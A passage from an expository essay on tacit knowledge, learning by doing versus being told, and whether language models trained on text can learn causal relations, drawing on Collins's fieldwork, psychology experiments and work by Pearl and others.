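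He also greased the thread with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin grease worked better than others', and the Glasgow researchers began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

Some of this was already in print. Braginsky's 1985 book mentions that a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal is important, and includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short loop. A reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch. The Glasgow group had been using a different grease.

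### What was unsaid, unnoticed or hard to say

Some tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't, because people keep tricks to themselves, or because an expert doesn't realise that a newcomer needs telling and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. The rough vacuum for practice runs is probably an example. Collins suggests that scientists should also report how hard an experiment was. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who knew that would not be discouraged by 20 failures.

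Other things go unsaid because nobody has noticed them. A visitor could build a working laser by copying the metal frame of a host who had no idea why the capacitor was placed where it was, and neither would know that their lasers worked because the lead was short. Once somebody had identified the inductance, one sentence was enough to explain it to everyone else.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. One of the Glasgow physicists explained to Collins that too much grease lets the thread wobble, while too little makes it stick and slip. Ben can learn this from Collins's paper and use it to explain an erratic reading. But the physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, and Ben couldn't do that after reading about it. Mary, the colour scientist, had the same trouble with red and green cards.

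Weighing the thread before and after greasing it might help, and Collins expected packaged equipment to replace much of the skill in time. He also recognises a deeper kind of know-how, like a native speaker's feel for grammar, that people may never be able to put into words. He found no sign that the Russians had to teach any of it to the Glasgow group, because both groups already shared it.

The visits also gave the Glasgow group better evidence. They believed the Russian results within days of arriving in Moscow, though they had never seen a high reading there. Their leader told Collins that Checkhov would predict that a certain change would make the reading worse, and when they made the change, it did. This is a good reason for trust, because someone who can predict the effects of interventions probably knows what causes what. A written list of such predictions, which a reader could test,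 would have given much the same assurance.

### Fluency without practice

Collins has also argued that people can learn a great deal about a practice without taking part in it. The idea goes back to debates about artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge, but he found an example of it and a name for it through his own fieldwork. He had followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with its physicists than with his fellow sociologists. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he could discuss their work with them. He calls this fluency *interactional expertise*, and the ability to do the work *contributory expertise*.

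Collins (2017), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes how he tested himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other physicists, who knew that one set of answers was from Collins, read both sets and tried to identify his. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006.

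The test was small, with all nine judges reading the same pair of transcripts. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that it also excluded mathematical questions. Somebody also edited out obvious signs of personal style.

Collins repeated the test in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. Three other specialists in the field averaged 27, and Collins got 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. On these questions, years of conversation in the field were more useful than a career in a neighbouring part of physics.

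Collins also found that his knowledge was out of date. One question was why engineers might build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, which pulls on the mirrors, and he marked the physicists' answers as wrong. Ten years earlier he would have been right, but the field had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. Ben's knowledge also goes out of date when an electrician rewires the relays after his postcard arrives.

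Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans argue that a community can't develop the language of tennis or physics unless some of its members play tennis or do physics. But once the language exists, they argue, an individual can come to understand the practice completely through language alone. They mean understanding that shows up in conversation, not the ability to play tennis. They call this a bold conjecture. They tried to refute it by asking blind people to pass as sighted in similar tests, and were surprised when it survived.

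*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the pair's 2007 book, objects to the ban on mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental physicist in the field, who said mathematics was central to the work. The sapphire paper supports this objection. In it, Collins treats Q as the number of seconds the ringing takes to halve, so a Q of 400 million would mean nearly 13 years. The formula gives 37 minutes, which fits much better with his remark that a good measurement takes about 20 minutes. A reader who had never been near the laboratory could catch this mistake with the formula, but a test without mathematics would not reveal it.

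Contributory expertise can come without much understanding of why something works. The physicist with four contradictory theories could build a laser without being able to say why it worked. Collins could follow explanations and apply them to new cases, as Alison Hills's list of abilities requires. In an argument in 2000, Barry Barish, the director of the American detector LIGO, told him that they could reach the required sensitivity mainly by scaling up a 40-metre prototype to 4 kilometres. Collins asked whether recycling the light, which the prototype hadn't done, might introduce new noise in the big machine. Barish agreed that it might, though he thought it would be a matter for engineering. Collins had learned enough by talking to ask a good what-if question.

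Interactional expertise is therefore closer to understanding why, but it is incomplete without calculation. Someone who could talk as Collins did and also do the mathematics would lack little except manual skill. But Collins's case doesn't show that reading is enough, because he learned by asking questions over coffee and being corrected, and Ben can't get corrections from his book.

### Is a dial reading just another text?

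The digits on a stopwatch and the line drawn by a chart recorder mean nothing to someone who can't interpret them. One could say that Ana reads her stopwatch much as Ben reads her letter, and that both of them depend on signs made by something else. If so, getting her numbers from the pendulum and not from other people may give Ana less of an advantage over Collins than it seems to.

People have to decide what an instrument's reading measures. The laser in Glasgow recorded how the vibration faded, but the record didn't show whether the crystal or the thread had absorbed the energy, so the physicists had to work that out.

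A reading depends on the system itself, while a sentence depends on what its writer believes about the system. If the crystal had rung for longer, the line on the chart would have been longer, whatever anybody in the room believed. Checkhov said the crystal would reach 100 million because he believed it would, and he was wrong. The Glasgow physicists believed it too, but their readings stayed at 20 million or below for three weeks. Kendall Walton made a similar point about pictures in 1984. A drawing shows what the artist thought was there, while a photograph can show something the photographer never noticed.

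This isn't the same as the difference between contact and text, since the Moscow notebooks were text and were right when Checkhov was not. Apart from copying errors, the times in Ana's notebook also depend on the pendulum, while the sentence "weight makes no difference" depends on what she concluded.

Instruments can mislead too, so people need some reason to trust them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people can trust a microscope without relying on a theory of light, because they can test it. They can draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, make it in metal and put it under the microscope. If they see the same grid and letters, the microscope is working. They can also inject fluid into a cell and watch the needle go in. When two microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles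 show the same tiny bodies in a blood cell, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the bodies were artifacts of both instruments.

Ana can check her stopwatch this way by cutting the cord to a quarter of its length and seeing whether the period halves. The sapphire result had similar support from an Australian group, which reported confirming it with tungsten wire instead of silk.

Such checks are harder when nobody knows what the answer should be. Collins calls this the *experimenters' regress*. People judge whether an experiment was competent by whether it gave the right result, but they need a competent experiment to find out what the right result is. Hacking's method can avoid this problem when experimenters can first try the instrument on something they made themselves. A reader can't run this check, but can read about someone else running it and understand why it matters.

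### What language models miss in scientific talk

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models miss some scientific knowledge because they learn from writing. New science starts in conversation among small groups of specialists who know each other, and only some of it reaches print, usually later. Collins and Thorne concede that models do well on settled science, but think models are unreliable on questions that specialists are still discussing.

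Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to several physicists in the field. One praised the writing and the figures, but they all decided not to follow it up. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that specialists learn to make these judgements by spending years in each other's company, while a model has only the text, where a fringe paper can look like any other.

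There is some evidence that written accounts leave out which papers specialists take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection whose claims his colleagues no longer believed, published a paper that Collins found nobody else had read. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a model depends on which texts it treats as reliable. Two physicists gave ChatGPT 5.1's answers about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, marks between 6 and 10 out of 10. The team then gave the model ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative, and most of the marks fell to 0. A person who followed the same instructions might have done no better.

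The other tests are less convincing. In the Monty Hall puzzle, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. After the contestant picks a box, the host opens another to show a goat, and a contestant who wants the car does better to switch. Collins and Thorne set the puzzle after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 all 20 models they asked advised switching, while all ten people who gave usable answers thought of the goat's value. But plenty of books mention that goats give milk and that cars need petrol, so the models can't have failed because the information exists only in speech. The test is also weak evidence about models released since. Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass once people had discussed the puzzle in print, so it is hard to see what success would count against their view.

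Collins, Grote and colleagues also told several models that LIGO had detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000, and asked them to write up the discovery for a journal. Only one or two noticed that the neutron star was impossibly heavy, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected the pair. Neither point requires tacit knowledge. A textbook formula gives the frequency of the waves just before the final plunge as about 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses. That is about 4 hertz here, and LIGO detects almost nothing below 10. The models also hadn't been asked whether the discovery was possible.

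The best reply to Collins and Thorne comes from Collins's own work. If a person can understand a practice through language alone, a model's lack of hands doesn't settle whether it can too, and what matters is which language it has learned from. Collins and Thorne treat emails between colleagues as a continuation of conversation, and emails are already text. They accept that a model might one day join a group of physicists and pick up their talk as Collins did, though they think it would still lack what he lacked, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. But much of that apprenticeship consists of textbooks and problem sets, which models have plenty of.

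A model could look up some of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper, such as the author's record and who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne object that such statistics would rule out every radical new idea. The physicists ran a similar risk, and one said he knew he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of implicit rules that shape what a system does. That may be right, but Collins is concerned with what specialists pass on to each other in person, and a model could have implicit rules without having any of that knowledge.

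Knowing which papers to ignore mostly means knowing whom to trust. This helps people find a true account of why something happens, but someone who already has that account can understand it without knowing whom to trust. The gap between what laboratory workers know and what is written down matters most for results so new that no reliable written account exists. Laboratories could narrow it by recording their meetings and giving a model the transcripts. Collins and Thorne agree that this has potential but think it would be dangerous, because groups of specialists control who takes part in their conversations, and nobody would control who takes part in the model's.

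## Do people understand more from testing things themselves than from being told?

Physicists who gave a model their transcripts would be giving it the results of other people's tests, as Ana does when she writes to Ben about the lamps. Psychologists have compared people who run their own tests with people who watch, receive somebody else's data or listen to a teacher. Those who test for themselves often do better, but the tasks range from sorting pictures to choosing between gambles, and only some require understanding why something happens.

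### Watching and intervening

In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) studied how people learn a causal chain, in which A causes B and B causes C. Participants saw many trials of data from a chain in which causes didn't always produce their effects. Some only observed, while others intervened. Everyone then picked the causal model they thought had most likely produced the data, and those who intervened picked the right one more often. In an earlier experiment in *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman (2002) found that observers systematically chose a wrong model.

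The obvious explanation is that the interveners had better data. Like the two boxes of lamps, the chain from A to B to C can produce the same record as the reverse chain, or as a system in which B causes both A and C. Setting B from outside distinguishes these systems, because only C responds in the original chain, only A responds in the reverse chain, and both respond if B is their common cause.

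But Lagnado and Sloman's second and third experiments ruled out differences in information as the reason for the advantage. Their fourth supported a simpler explanation based on timing. People who have just changed something can assume that they probably caused whatever changes next.

This shortcut is useful but unreliable. In box B, where neither lamp affects the other, Ana may still credit herself if the green lamp happens to light when she forces the red one on, just as the priests of Murcia could credit themselves when it rained. Ana can also write in her letter that the green lamp lit a moment after she switched on the red one. So the advantage of intervening comes partly from timing, which a written account can also convey.

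Choosing the right model is part of understanding, because a person can say what would have happened if something had been different only if they know what depends on what. But choosing the right model doesn't show that the person can explain how A produces B.

Children may not need to intervene themselves. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) reports that from the age of 6 or 7, children could use their interventions to work out a causal chain, and that those who chose more informative interventions drew better conclusions. In its second experiment, children who neither chose nor carried out the interventions did just as well. But children in that experiment did no better when the interventions were more informative, so they may have been learning in some other way.

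### Why the same data can help one person more than another

Someone who chooses the tests usually gets different data from someone who doesn't. Psychologists separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the data with a yoked design, in which one learner chooses the tests and a second receives the same data without choosing.

Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, used this design with 180 students at New York University. The students saw pictures of television antennas, each a circle with a line through it, and had to learn which of two channels an antenna received. For some students the channel depended on either the size of the circle or the angle of the line, and for others it depended on a combination of both. The antennas sometimes picked up the wrong channel.

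One group designed antennas and saw which channel each received. A second group saw randomly generated antennas. Each member of a third group saw the antennas that one member of the first group had designed, in the same order. After every 16 examples, everyone classified 32 new antennas without feedback, eight times in all.

The designers were more accurate than both other groups on both kinds of rule. The yoked students did no better than the students who saw random examples. Designers who tested antennas close to the boundary between the channels learned more, but their yoked partners got no benefit from seeing those same antennas.

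As a simplified example, suppose that antennas more than 62 millimetres wide receive channel 2 and the rest receive channel 1.

1. Ana suspects that size matters. She has seen a 50-millimetre antenna receive channel 1 and a 75-millimetre one receive channel 2, so she knows that the boundary lies between them.
2. She tests an antenna halfway between. Whichever channel it receives, the answer halves the gap, and five such tests shrink it from 25 millimetres to less than one.
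3. Ben sees the same five antennas, but he suspects that the angle matters. Ana has kept the angle the same, so he sees identical angles with different channels. This counts against his idea, but he may blame the faulty antennas, and it doesn't tell him what to think instead.
4. Later he begins to suspect size. By then Ana is testing something else, and he has forgotten the five sizes, because each answer was on the screen for only a second and a half.

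Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, argue that choosing their own data helps people learn because they collect data that test the hypothesis they have in mind. Those data may be much less useful to somebody with a different hypothesis. The rival explanation is that choosing makes people more attentive and motivated.

In the 2014 experiment, choosing examples helped people learn one-feature rules but not rules that combined size and angle, where they kept trying one-feature rules. If the benefit came only from attention, choosing should have helped with both. Markant (2016), in *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*, followed this up with 112 people, all of whom chose their own examples. Half worked with circles and lines like the antennas, and half with rectangles, whose height and width are easy to compare. The table gives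 the percentage of new examples they classified correctly.

| | One-feature rule | Two-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Circles with a line | 94% | 71% |
| Rectangles | 81% | 88% |

All four groups had the same control over the data, but they differed in whether the pictures suggested the right kind of rule. In a second experiment, people learned how much fertiliser and how much of another chemical a crop needed. When they saw one amount in kilograms and the other in litres, they scored 95% on one-feature rules and 76% on two-feature rules. When they saw both as percentages of a mixture, they scored 86% on each kind of rule.

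The evidence about two-feature rules is mixed. Choosing examples helped people learn these rules in 2010, and again when MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment online. They also confirmed that yoked learners, who saw the same examples the choosers had picked, did worse than the choosers. In a further experiment, some people received examples before choosing their own, and others did the reverse. Those who received examples first improved more and later chose more informative ones.

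An ideal reasoner who considered every possible rule and forgot nothing would learn the same from the data no matter who chose them. The advantage of choosing the data oneself therefore depends on human limits. Ben's notebook removes some of those limits, because he can go back to Ana's five antennas once he suspects that size matters. The yoked students couldn't review earlier examples, and nobody told them the rule. One sentence giving the 62-millimetre boundary would presumably have let Ben outperform most of the designers. Neither he nor the designers would know why wide antennas receive channel 2, because the task measures how well people learn a pattern and gives no reason for it.

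### Teaching children to run a fair test

The psychologist Jean Piaget wrote that a child who is taught something too early is "kept from inventing it and consequently from understanding it completely". Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, tested this idea with 112 children aged about 8 to 10.

The children had two ramps and could vary the slope, the surface, the length of the run and the type of ball. They had to design experiments to show what makes a ball roll further. A fair test changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. If a golf ball on a steep, smooth ramp beats a rubber ball on a shallow, rough one, the result doesn't show which difference was responsible. Ana made the same mistake when she swapped a small lead ball for a large one and also lengthened her pendulum.

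All the children first designed four experiments. Then one group watched an experimenter set up good and bad tests and explain why each was good or bad, while the other group went on designing experiments without any comment. Each child then designed four more, and Klahr and Nigam counted children as having mastered the method if they got at least three right. Leaving out eight children who already knew the method, 40 of the 52 who received instruction mastered it (77%), compared with 12 of the 52 left to discover it (23%).

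Piaget's claim was about depth of understanding, so the more interesting test came a week later. Another experimenter, who didn't know which group each child had been in, asked the children to criticise two flawed science-fair posters, one about whether holes in a ping-pong ball affect how far it flies and the other about whether boys or girls have better memories.

| Children | Number | Average number of valid criticisms |
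|---|---|---|
| Already knew the method | 8 | 15.1 |
| Mastered it by discovery | 12 | 13.8 |
| Mastered it through instruction | 40 | 12.5 |
| Did not master it, left to discover | 40 | 9.1 |
| Did not master it, received instruction | 12 | 8.2 |

Children who learned the method from a teacher applied it to new material about as well as those who discovered it themselves. Only 12 children discovered it, too few to rule out an advantage for discovery of up to four criticisms. But those 12 were probably among the most able, while instruction also worked for children who would never have found the method alone.

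Dean and Kuhn (2005) objected that a single short session is an unfair test of discovery. Children develop these skills without instruction if they meet the same kind of problem repeatedly over a long time, and Dean and Kuhn think they also gain a better sense of when and why to use a strategy. This is a plausible argument for giving discovery more time, but it doesn't show that children who have learned from a teacher can't reach the same point. Klahr and Nigam also cite an earlier study in which children who had been taught still did better than others on an unfamiliar test of experimental design seven months later.

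Criticising an unfamiliar poster comes closer to testing understanding than sorting antennas does, because the child has to notice what else could explain the result. But both groups handled the ramps, so the experiment compared two ways of learning a method rather than comparing hands-on work with reading.

### Physics laboratories and a spinning wheel

Many universities run laboratory classes on the assumption that seeing physics at work helps students understand the lectures. Holmes, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *Value added or misattributed?*, measured the effect in nine introductory courses at three very different American universities. Each course had optional laboratory classes meant to reinforce the lectures.

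Students who took the laboratory classes tended to be stronger already, so Holmes and colleagues couldn't simply compare grades. They divided the final exam questions into those on topics the laboratory had covered and those on other topics, then subtracted each student's score on the second set from their score on the first. If the laboratory students averaged 72% on laboratory topics and 68% on the rest, while the other students averaged 65% and 61%, both groups would have a difference of 4 points, and the laboratory would have added nothing.

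The laboratory's average benefit was 0.24 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.67, so a benefit of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. Two of the researchers wrote in Physics Today that they had thought it reasonable to hope for a boost of about 30% on these questions, since the laboratory took up 30% of teaching time.

A laboratory might help students understand ideas without helping them calculate, so the researchers also looked at questions that students could answer by reasoning without calculation. In the six courses with the necessary data, the benefit on these questions was −0.62 points (standard error 1.58). The midterm exams showed no significant benefit either.

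The likely reason is that students in these classes spend most of their attention on following instructions, operating unfamiliar equipment and writing reports in the required format, and may not think about the physics the experiment was designed to teach. *Skills-focused lab instruction improves critical thinking skills and experimentation views* (Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes, 2022) found that laboratories do more good when they aim to teach experimental skills. For example, students in some newer classes time a pendulum released at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees, and improve their measurements until they can tell the two periods apart. For a metre-long pendulum, the difference is about a hundredth of a second. Students who detect it have shown that the textbook formula, which gives the same period for both angles, is slightly wrong.

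Of these experiments, the study of laboratory classes comes closest to comparing Ana with Ben. All the students had the same lectures and homework, but only some also took the laboratory and worked with the apparatus. Exams measure memory as well as understanding, but the result was the same on questions that needed only reasoning. The method assumes that what students learn in a laboratory helps mainly with the topics it covers, and the average could hide gains by some students and losses by others.

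Kontra, Lyons and colleagues (2015), in *Physical Experience Enhances Science Learning*, found that physical experience helped students learn. Students held an axle with two bicycle wheels spinning on it and tilted it from horizontal to vertical while trying to keep a laser pointer on a line on the wall. A spinning wheel has angular momentum, which depends on its mass, size and speed and points along the axle. Changing that direction takes a twisting force, or torque, so when a student tilts the axle upwards, it swings sideways in their hands.

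Ben could calculate how hard he would have to push. Suppose each wheel has 1 kilogram of mass at a radius of 0.3 metres and both turn twice a second in the same direction. Their combined angular momentum is about 2.3 kilogram metres squared per second. Tilting the axle through a quarter turn in one second takes a torque of about 3.6 newton metres. With his hands 40 centimetres apart, he would have to push sideways with about 9 newtons in each hand, roughly the force needed to hold up a bag of sugar. Ben might calculate the force correctly and still be surprised by its direction.

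According to UChicago News, students who tilted the axle did better on a later test than students who only watched. When the students who had tilted it later reasoned about the same ideas, brain scans showed more activity in areas involved in sensation and movement, and this activity was associated with higher quiz scores. In a college physics class that randomly assigned students to tilt or watch, those who tilted got quiz grades about 7% higher, though the two groups had similar grades on other quizzes.

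The classroom result is more convincing because students were assigned to groups at random rather than choosing for themselves. Sian Beilock, one of the researchers, told the Association for Psychological Science that reading about a concept or seeing a demonstration "is not the same as physically experiencing what you are learning about". However, the experiment compared doing with watching, not with a fuller explanation. A paragraph telling the watchers to expect a sideways push might have closed some of the gap. Torque is also an unusually favourable case, because few people have ever felt a spinning wheel resist them, and they can feel it directly, unlike the lycopene in a tomato absorbing green light.

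### Being told the odds

Research on risk compares measurement and description more directly, because a probability is easy to write down. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave people pairs of options. One group read each option's payoffs and their probabilities. The other group saw two buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to sample the payoffs, and then made one choice that counted. The table gives the share of each group that chose the gamble.

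| Gamble | Safe option | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The people who sampled behaved as if the rare outcome mattered less. They risked winning nothing in the first case, passed up the chance at a large prize in the second, and ignored the risk of a large loss in the third. People who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes more weight than their probability deserves. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

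Much of the gap arises because people take too few samples. The typical participant pressed the buttons 15 times, or seven or eight times per option. The chance of never seeing a 10% outcome in seven tries is 0.9⁷, which is about 48%. So nearly half of the people who tried an option seven times would never see its rare win or loss, and would reasonably choose as if it didn't happen.

In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined such studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, which covered more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that a gap remained when sampling error was close to zero. Two people with practically the same information may therefore choose differently because one read it and the other saw it happen. The gap was especially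 clear when one option was safe.

These experiments measure choices, not understanding, since someone may know exactly how likely a loss is and still worry about it too much. But the experiments still count against the general claim that direct experience gives better evidence than a written account. Someone who reads a correct leaflet about a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand knows more about it than someone who has taken the medicine twenty times without trouble.

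### Advice and practice together

Outside the laboratory, people usually get some advice and then try things for themselves. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied this with ten simple video games in which coloured squares moved around a grid. Players had to find out what each colour did and how to win. In one game, they had to discover which objects turn into new ones when pushed together.

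Of the 120 people in the analysis, a third learned only by playing, a third also read advice from an earlier player, and a third read advice from a computer model. Human advice cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when a game had hidden rules or several dangers, and least when success depended on quick reactions.

In the game about combining objects, not everyone who was free to experiment did it well. Among people without advice, a quarter tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the model, but 40% couldn't solve even two of the four levels. Players who read about the key mechanism in advance found the right combinations much sooner.

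Advice can also mislead. About 11% of the messages contained errors. In one game, a player who read a false warning about harmless green blocks avoided them for the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average and learned they were safe. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that accurate teaching helps children learn the target material quickly but also narrows the possibilities they consider, because a child reasonably assumes that a helpful teacher would have mentioned anything else that mattered.

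The computer model treats advice and experience as two kinds of evidence about the rules. It considers many possible sets of rules, T, and rates each one in the light of its experience, E, and the language it has received, L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The first term is the probability of the events in the game if the rules were T. The second is the probability that a person who believed T would write that message, which a language model estimates. The last term is higher for simpler rules.

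Suppose a player thinks yellow squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and then reads "avoid yellow". If 60% of people who believed yellow was deadly would write this, but only 3% of those who believed it was harmless, the odds become 20 to 1 that yellow is deadly. Then the player bumps into a yellow square and survives. If the chance of surviving a deadly square is only 1%, the odds that yellow is deadly fall to 1 to 5, or about 17%. The touch outweighs the message here because it is stronger evidence, but words could also support the conclusion that yellow is harmless. Ana's letter about the lamps worked in the same way.

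Colas and colleagues also gave a version of the model the complete and correct rules. It solved most of the games within its first life, while the version that had to discover the rules needed a median of 2.5 attempts. The model with the rules still had to see where the squares were, just as Ben would have to look at the hall clock to say whether it runs slow, but it could plan around a yellow square without touching one first.

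None of the experiments included a group that got the complete rules and answered questions without playing, so the results can't show that being told is not enough for understanding. The quick-reaction games come closest to showing a limit on advice, but a player who knows exactly why the aliens win may still react too slowly to shoot them.

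## Can a model trained only on text learn what causes what?

The computer model in the video-game study received the complete rules and had a built-in method for reasoning from them. A text-trained model starts with neither, and nobody tells it which sentences describe causes. Some researchers argue that such a system can't learn what causes what, however much it reads.

### The argument from prediction

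Judea Pearl argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that learning machines of the time, including neural networks, were stuck on association, the lowest of his three levels of causal reasoning. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too, but they can't show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change. Pearl thought a system that only optimises some property of its data, and refers to nothing outside them, can't answer questions about interventions, however cleverly it fits the data.

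Tiehen, the philosopher who used the prayers in Murcia as an example, applied this to language models in 2026. His argument runs as follows.

1. Language models learn only statistical patterns in their training data.
2. Statistical patterns don't settle what causes what.
3. A person or machine can get past this only by starting with causal assumptions that it didn't learn from its data.
4. Standard language models don't start with any.
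5. So language models can't learn or understand causes.

Tiehen is mainly interested in what follows for minds. He thinks understanding other people means having a causal theory of them, which includes claims such as "fear causes flight". You could teach a machine the word "pain" by telling it that pain is whatever bodily damage causes and that pain causes anxiety, but only if the machine already understood "causes". Tiehen concludes that language models have no grasp of pain, belief or intention, and therefore can't really assert anything. He accepts that the same reasoning denies them an understanding of ordinary physical objects, which would include pendulums.

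He doesn't think all computers have this problem, since a programmer could supply the causal assumptions by hand. There is little to dispute in the second premise, which the causal hierarchy theorem supports. The argument depends on what the training data are about.

### Patterns in words about causes

Suppose a network has to learn about box B, in which a hidden coin controls both lamps. Records of the lamps left alone would not be enough to identify the box, just as watching them was not enough for Ana. But suppose the network learns instead from Ana's letters, some of which say that the red lamp came on by itself and others that she forced it on. After "The red lamp came on by itself, and the green lamp was", the next word is "on" 80% of the time. After "I forced the red lamp on, and the green lamp was", it is "on" only half the time.

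For each word, training gives the network a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If the network gives "on" a probability of 0.8 after both sentences, its average penalty on Ana's forced trials is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.32. If it gives "on" a probability of 0.5 on those trials, the penalty is 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.5, the right answer about the intervention.

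The model has still learned an association between one string of words and the next. But if Ana is truthful, the probability it has learned is also the probability that the green lamp is on when somebody forces the red one on, which belongs to Pearl's second level. Tiehen's first premise can therefore be true even if a model can learn causal relations from text. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) makes the same point by distinguishing passively received data from observational data. One example is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then reasons that a cake will get her into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller.

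Pearl had already conceded this in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. Asked about ChatGPT, he said he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for text that itself contains causal information. He said the restrictions that kept machines on the first level "do not hold anymore" when the data are text. He compared the situation to learning from teachers who can't experiment and who themselves learned from books. Tiehen cites this interview to show that Pearl's claim covers language models, but in it Pearl withdraws the reason Tiehen relies on.

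Pearl still had another objection, that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. He had asked it about a prisoner facing two riflemen who both fire when the captain signals, and whether the prisoner would still be alive if the first rifleman had not fired. With some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him. Pearl expected it to need the same help with a problem about inoculations that had the same structure.

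### Causal parrots

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues expressed this objection by calling language models "causal parrots". According to Butkus's (2025) summary on Bluesky, they accept that text contains causal information but think language models memorise and recite it without having causal models.

An earlier paper by Willig, Zečević and colleagues, *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), describes how this could happen, using altitude as an example. Air gets colder with altitude, so people write that altitude affects temperature. A model that has read enough of these sentences can answer "yes" when asked whether altitude affects temperature, without using any temperature readings. Willig and colleagues call this a correlation on top of causation. Similarly, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel Prizes, and a reader can learn the hidden common cause from a sentence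 saying that wealth explains both.

A parrot in this sense would be like the boy whose father told him that faulty wiring burned the house down. It would have the right answer but be unable to use it. Willig and colleagues tested three models of the time and found results that fit this picture fairly well. GPT-3, which performed best, correctly answered 11 of 15 abstract questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. It also correctly answered 21 of 36 questions about everyday physics, and suggested that a woman who couldn't move a heavy stone could use a metal rod as a lever. But it failed on a causal chain of six variables. It also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but got this right when the question mentioned that most people say the metal is heavier.

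The results would also fit a system that reasons badly about causes, and the models are now four years old. Most of the everyday questions were poor tests, because a model could have read the answers in its training text. The parrot argument is right that a correct answer about a well-known cause is no evidence that a model worked anything out.

A model might still learn to do more than recite. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, argues that a powerful enough learner should be able to get beyond quoting. Emadi's lighting system suggests why. With ten relays, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to hold off, and each has a result for ten lamps, so a complete set of reports contains 10,240 yes-or-no facts. The wiring that produces them can be described with only 100. A network that has to predict any of those reports could memorise them all,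 but it would need far less memory if it learned the wiring. Researchers can test whether a network actually learns the wiring during training by using systems that nobody has written about.

### 59,049 invented systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte built such a test. They invented a small language, generated text in it about artificial causal systems, and trained a GPT-style network to predict the next symbol. The network began with no knowledge of English or anything else.

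Each system has four variables, and each variable follows the equation

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i, summing over i < j

Here U_j is a small random disturbance, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the effect of variable i on variable j. Each of the four constants and six possible effects can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems.

The text contained two types of string, both of which identified a system by four letters. A data string recorded an outside intervention on at most two variables and the values that followed, including the random disturbances. An inference string contained a counterfactual question and its answer. It listed one or two observed values, different values for at most two variables, and the mean and spread of what each variable would then have been.

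A system with two variables shows what a counterfactual question requires. Suppose V₁ = 1 + U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂. On one occasion, V₁ was 1.2 and V₂ was 0.9. What would V₂ have been if somebody had set V₁ to 3?

1. V₂ was 0.3 lower than V₁, so the disturbance U₂ on that occasion was −0.3.
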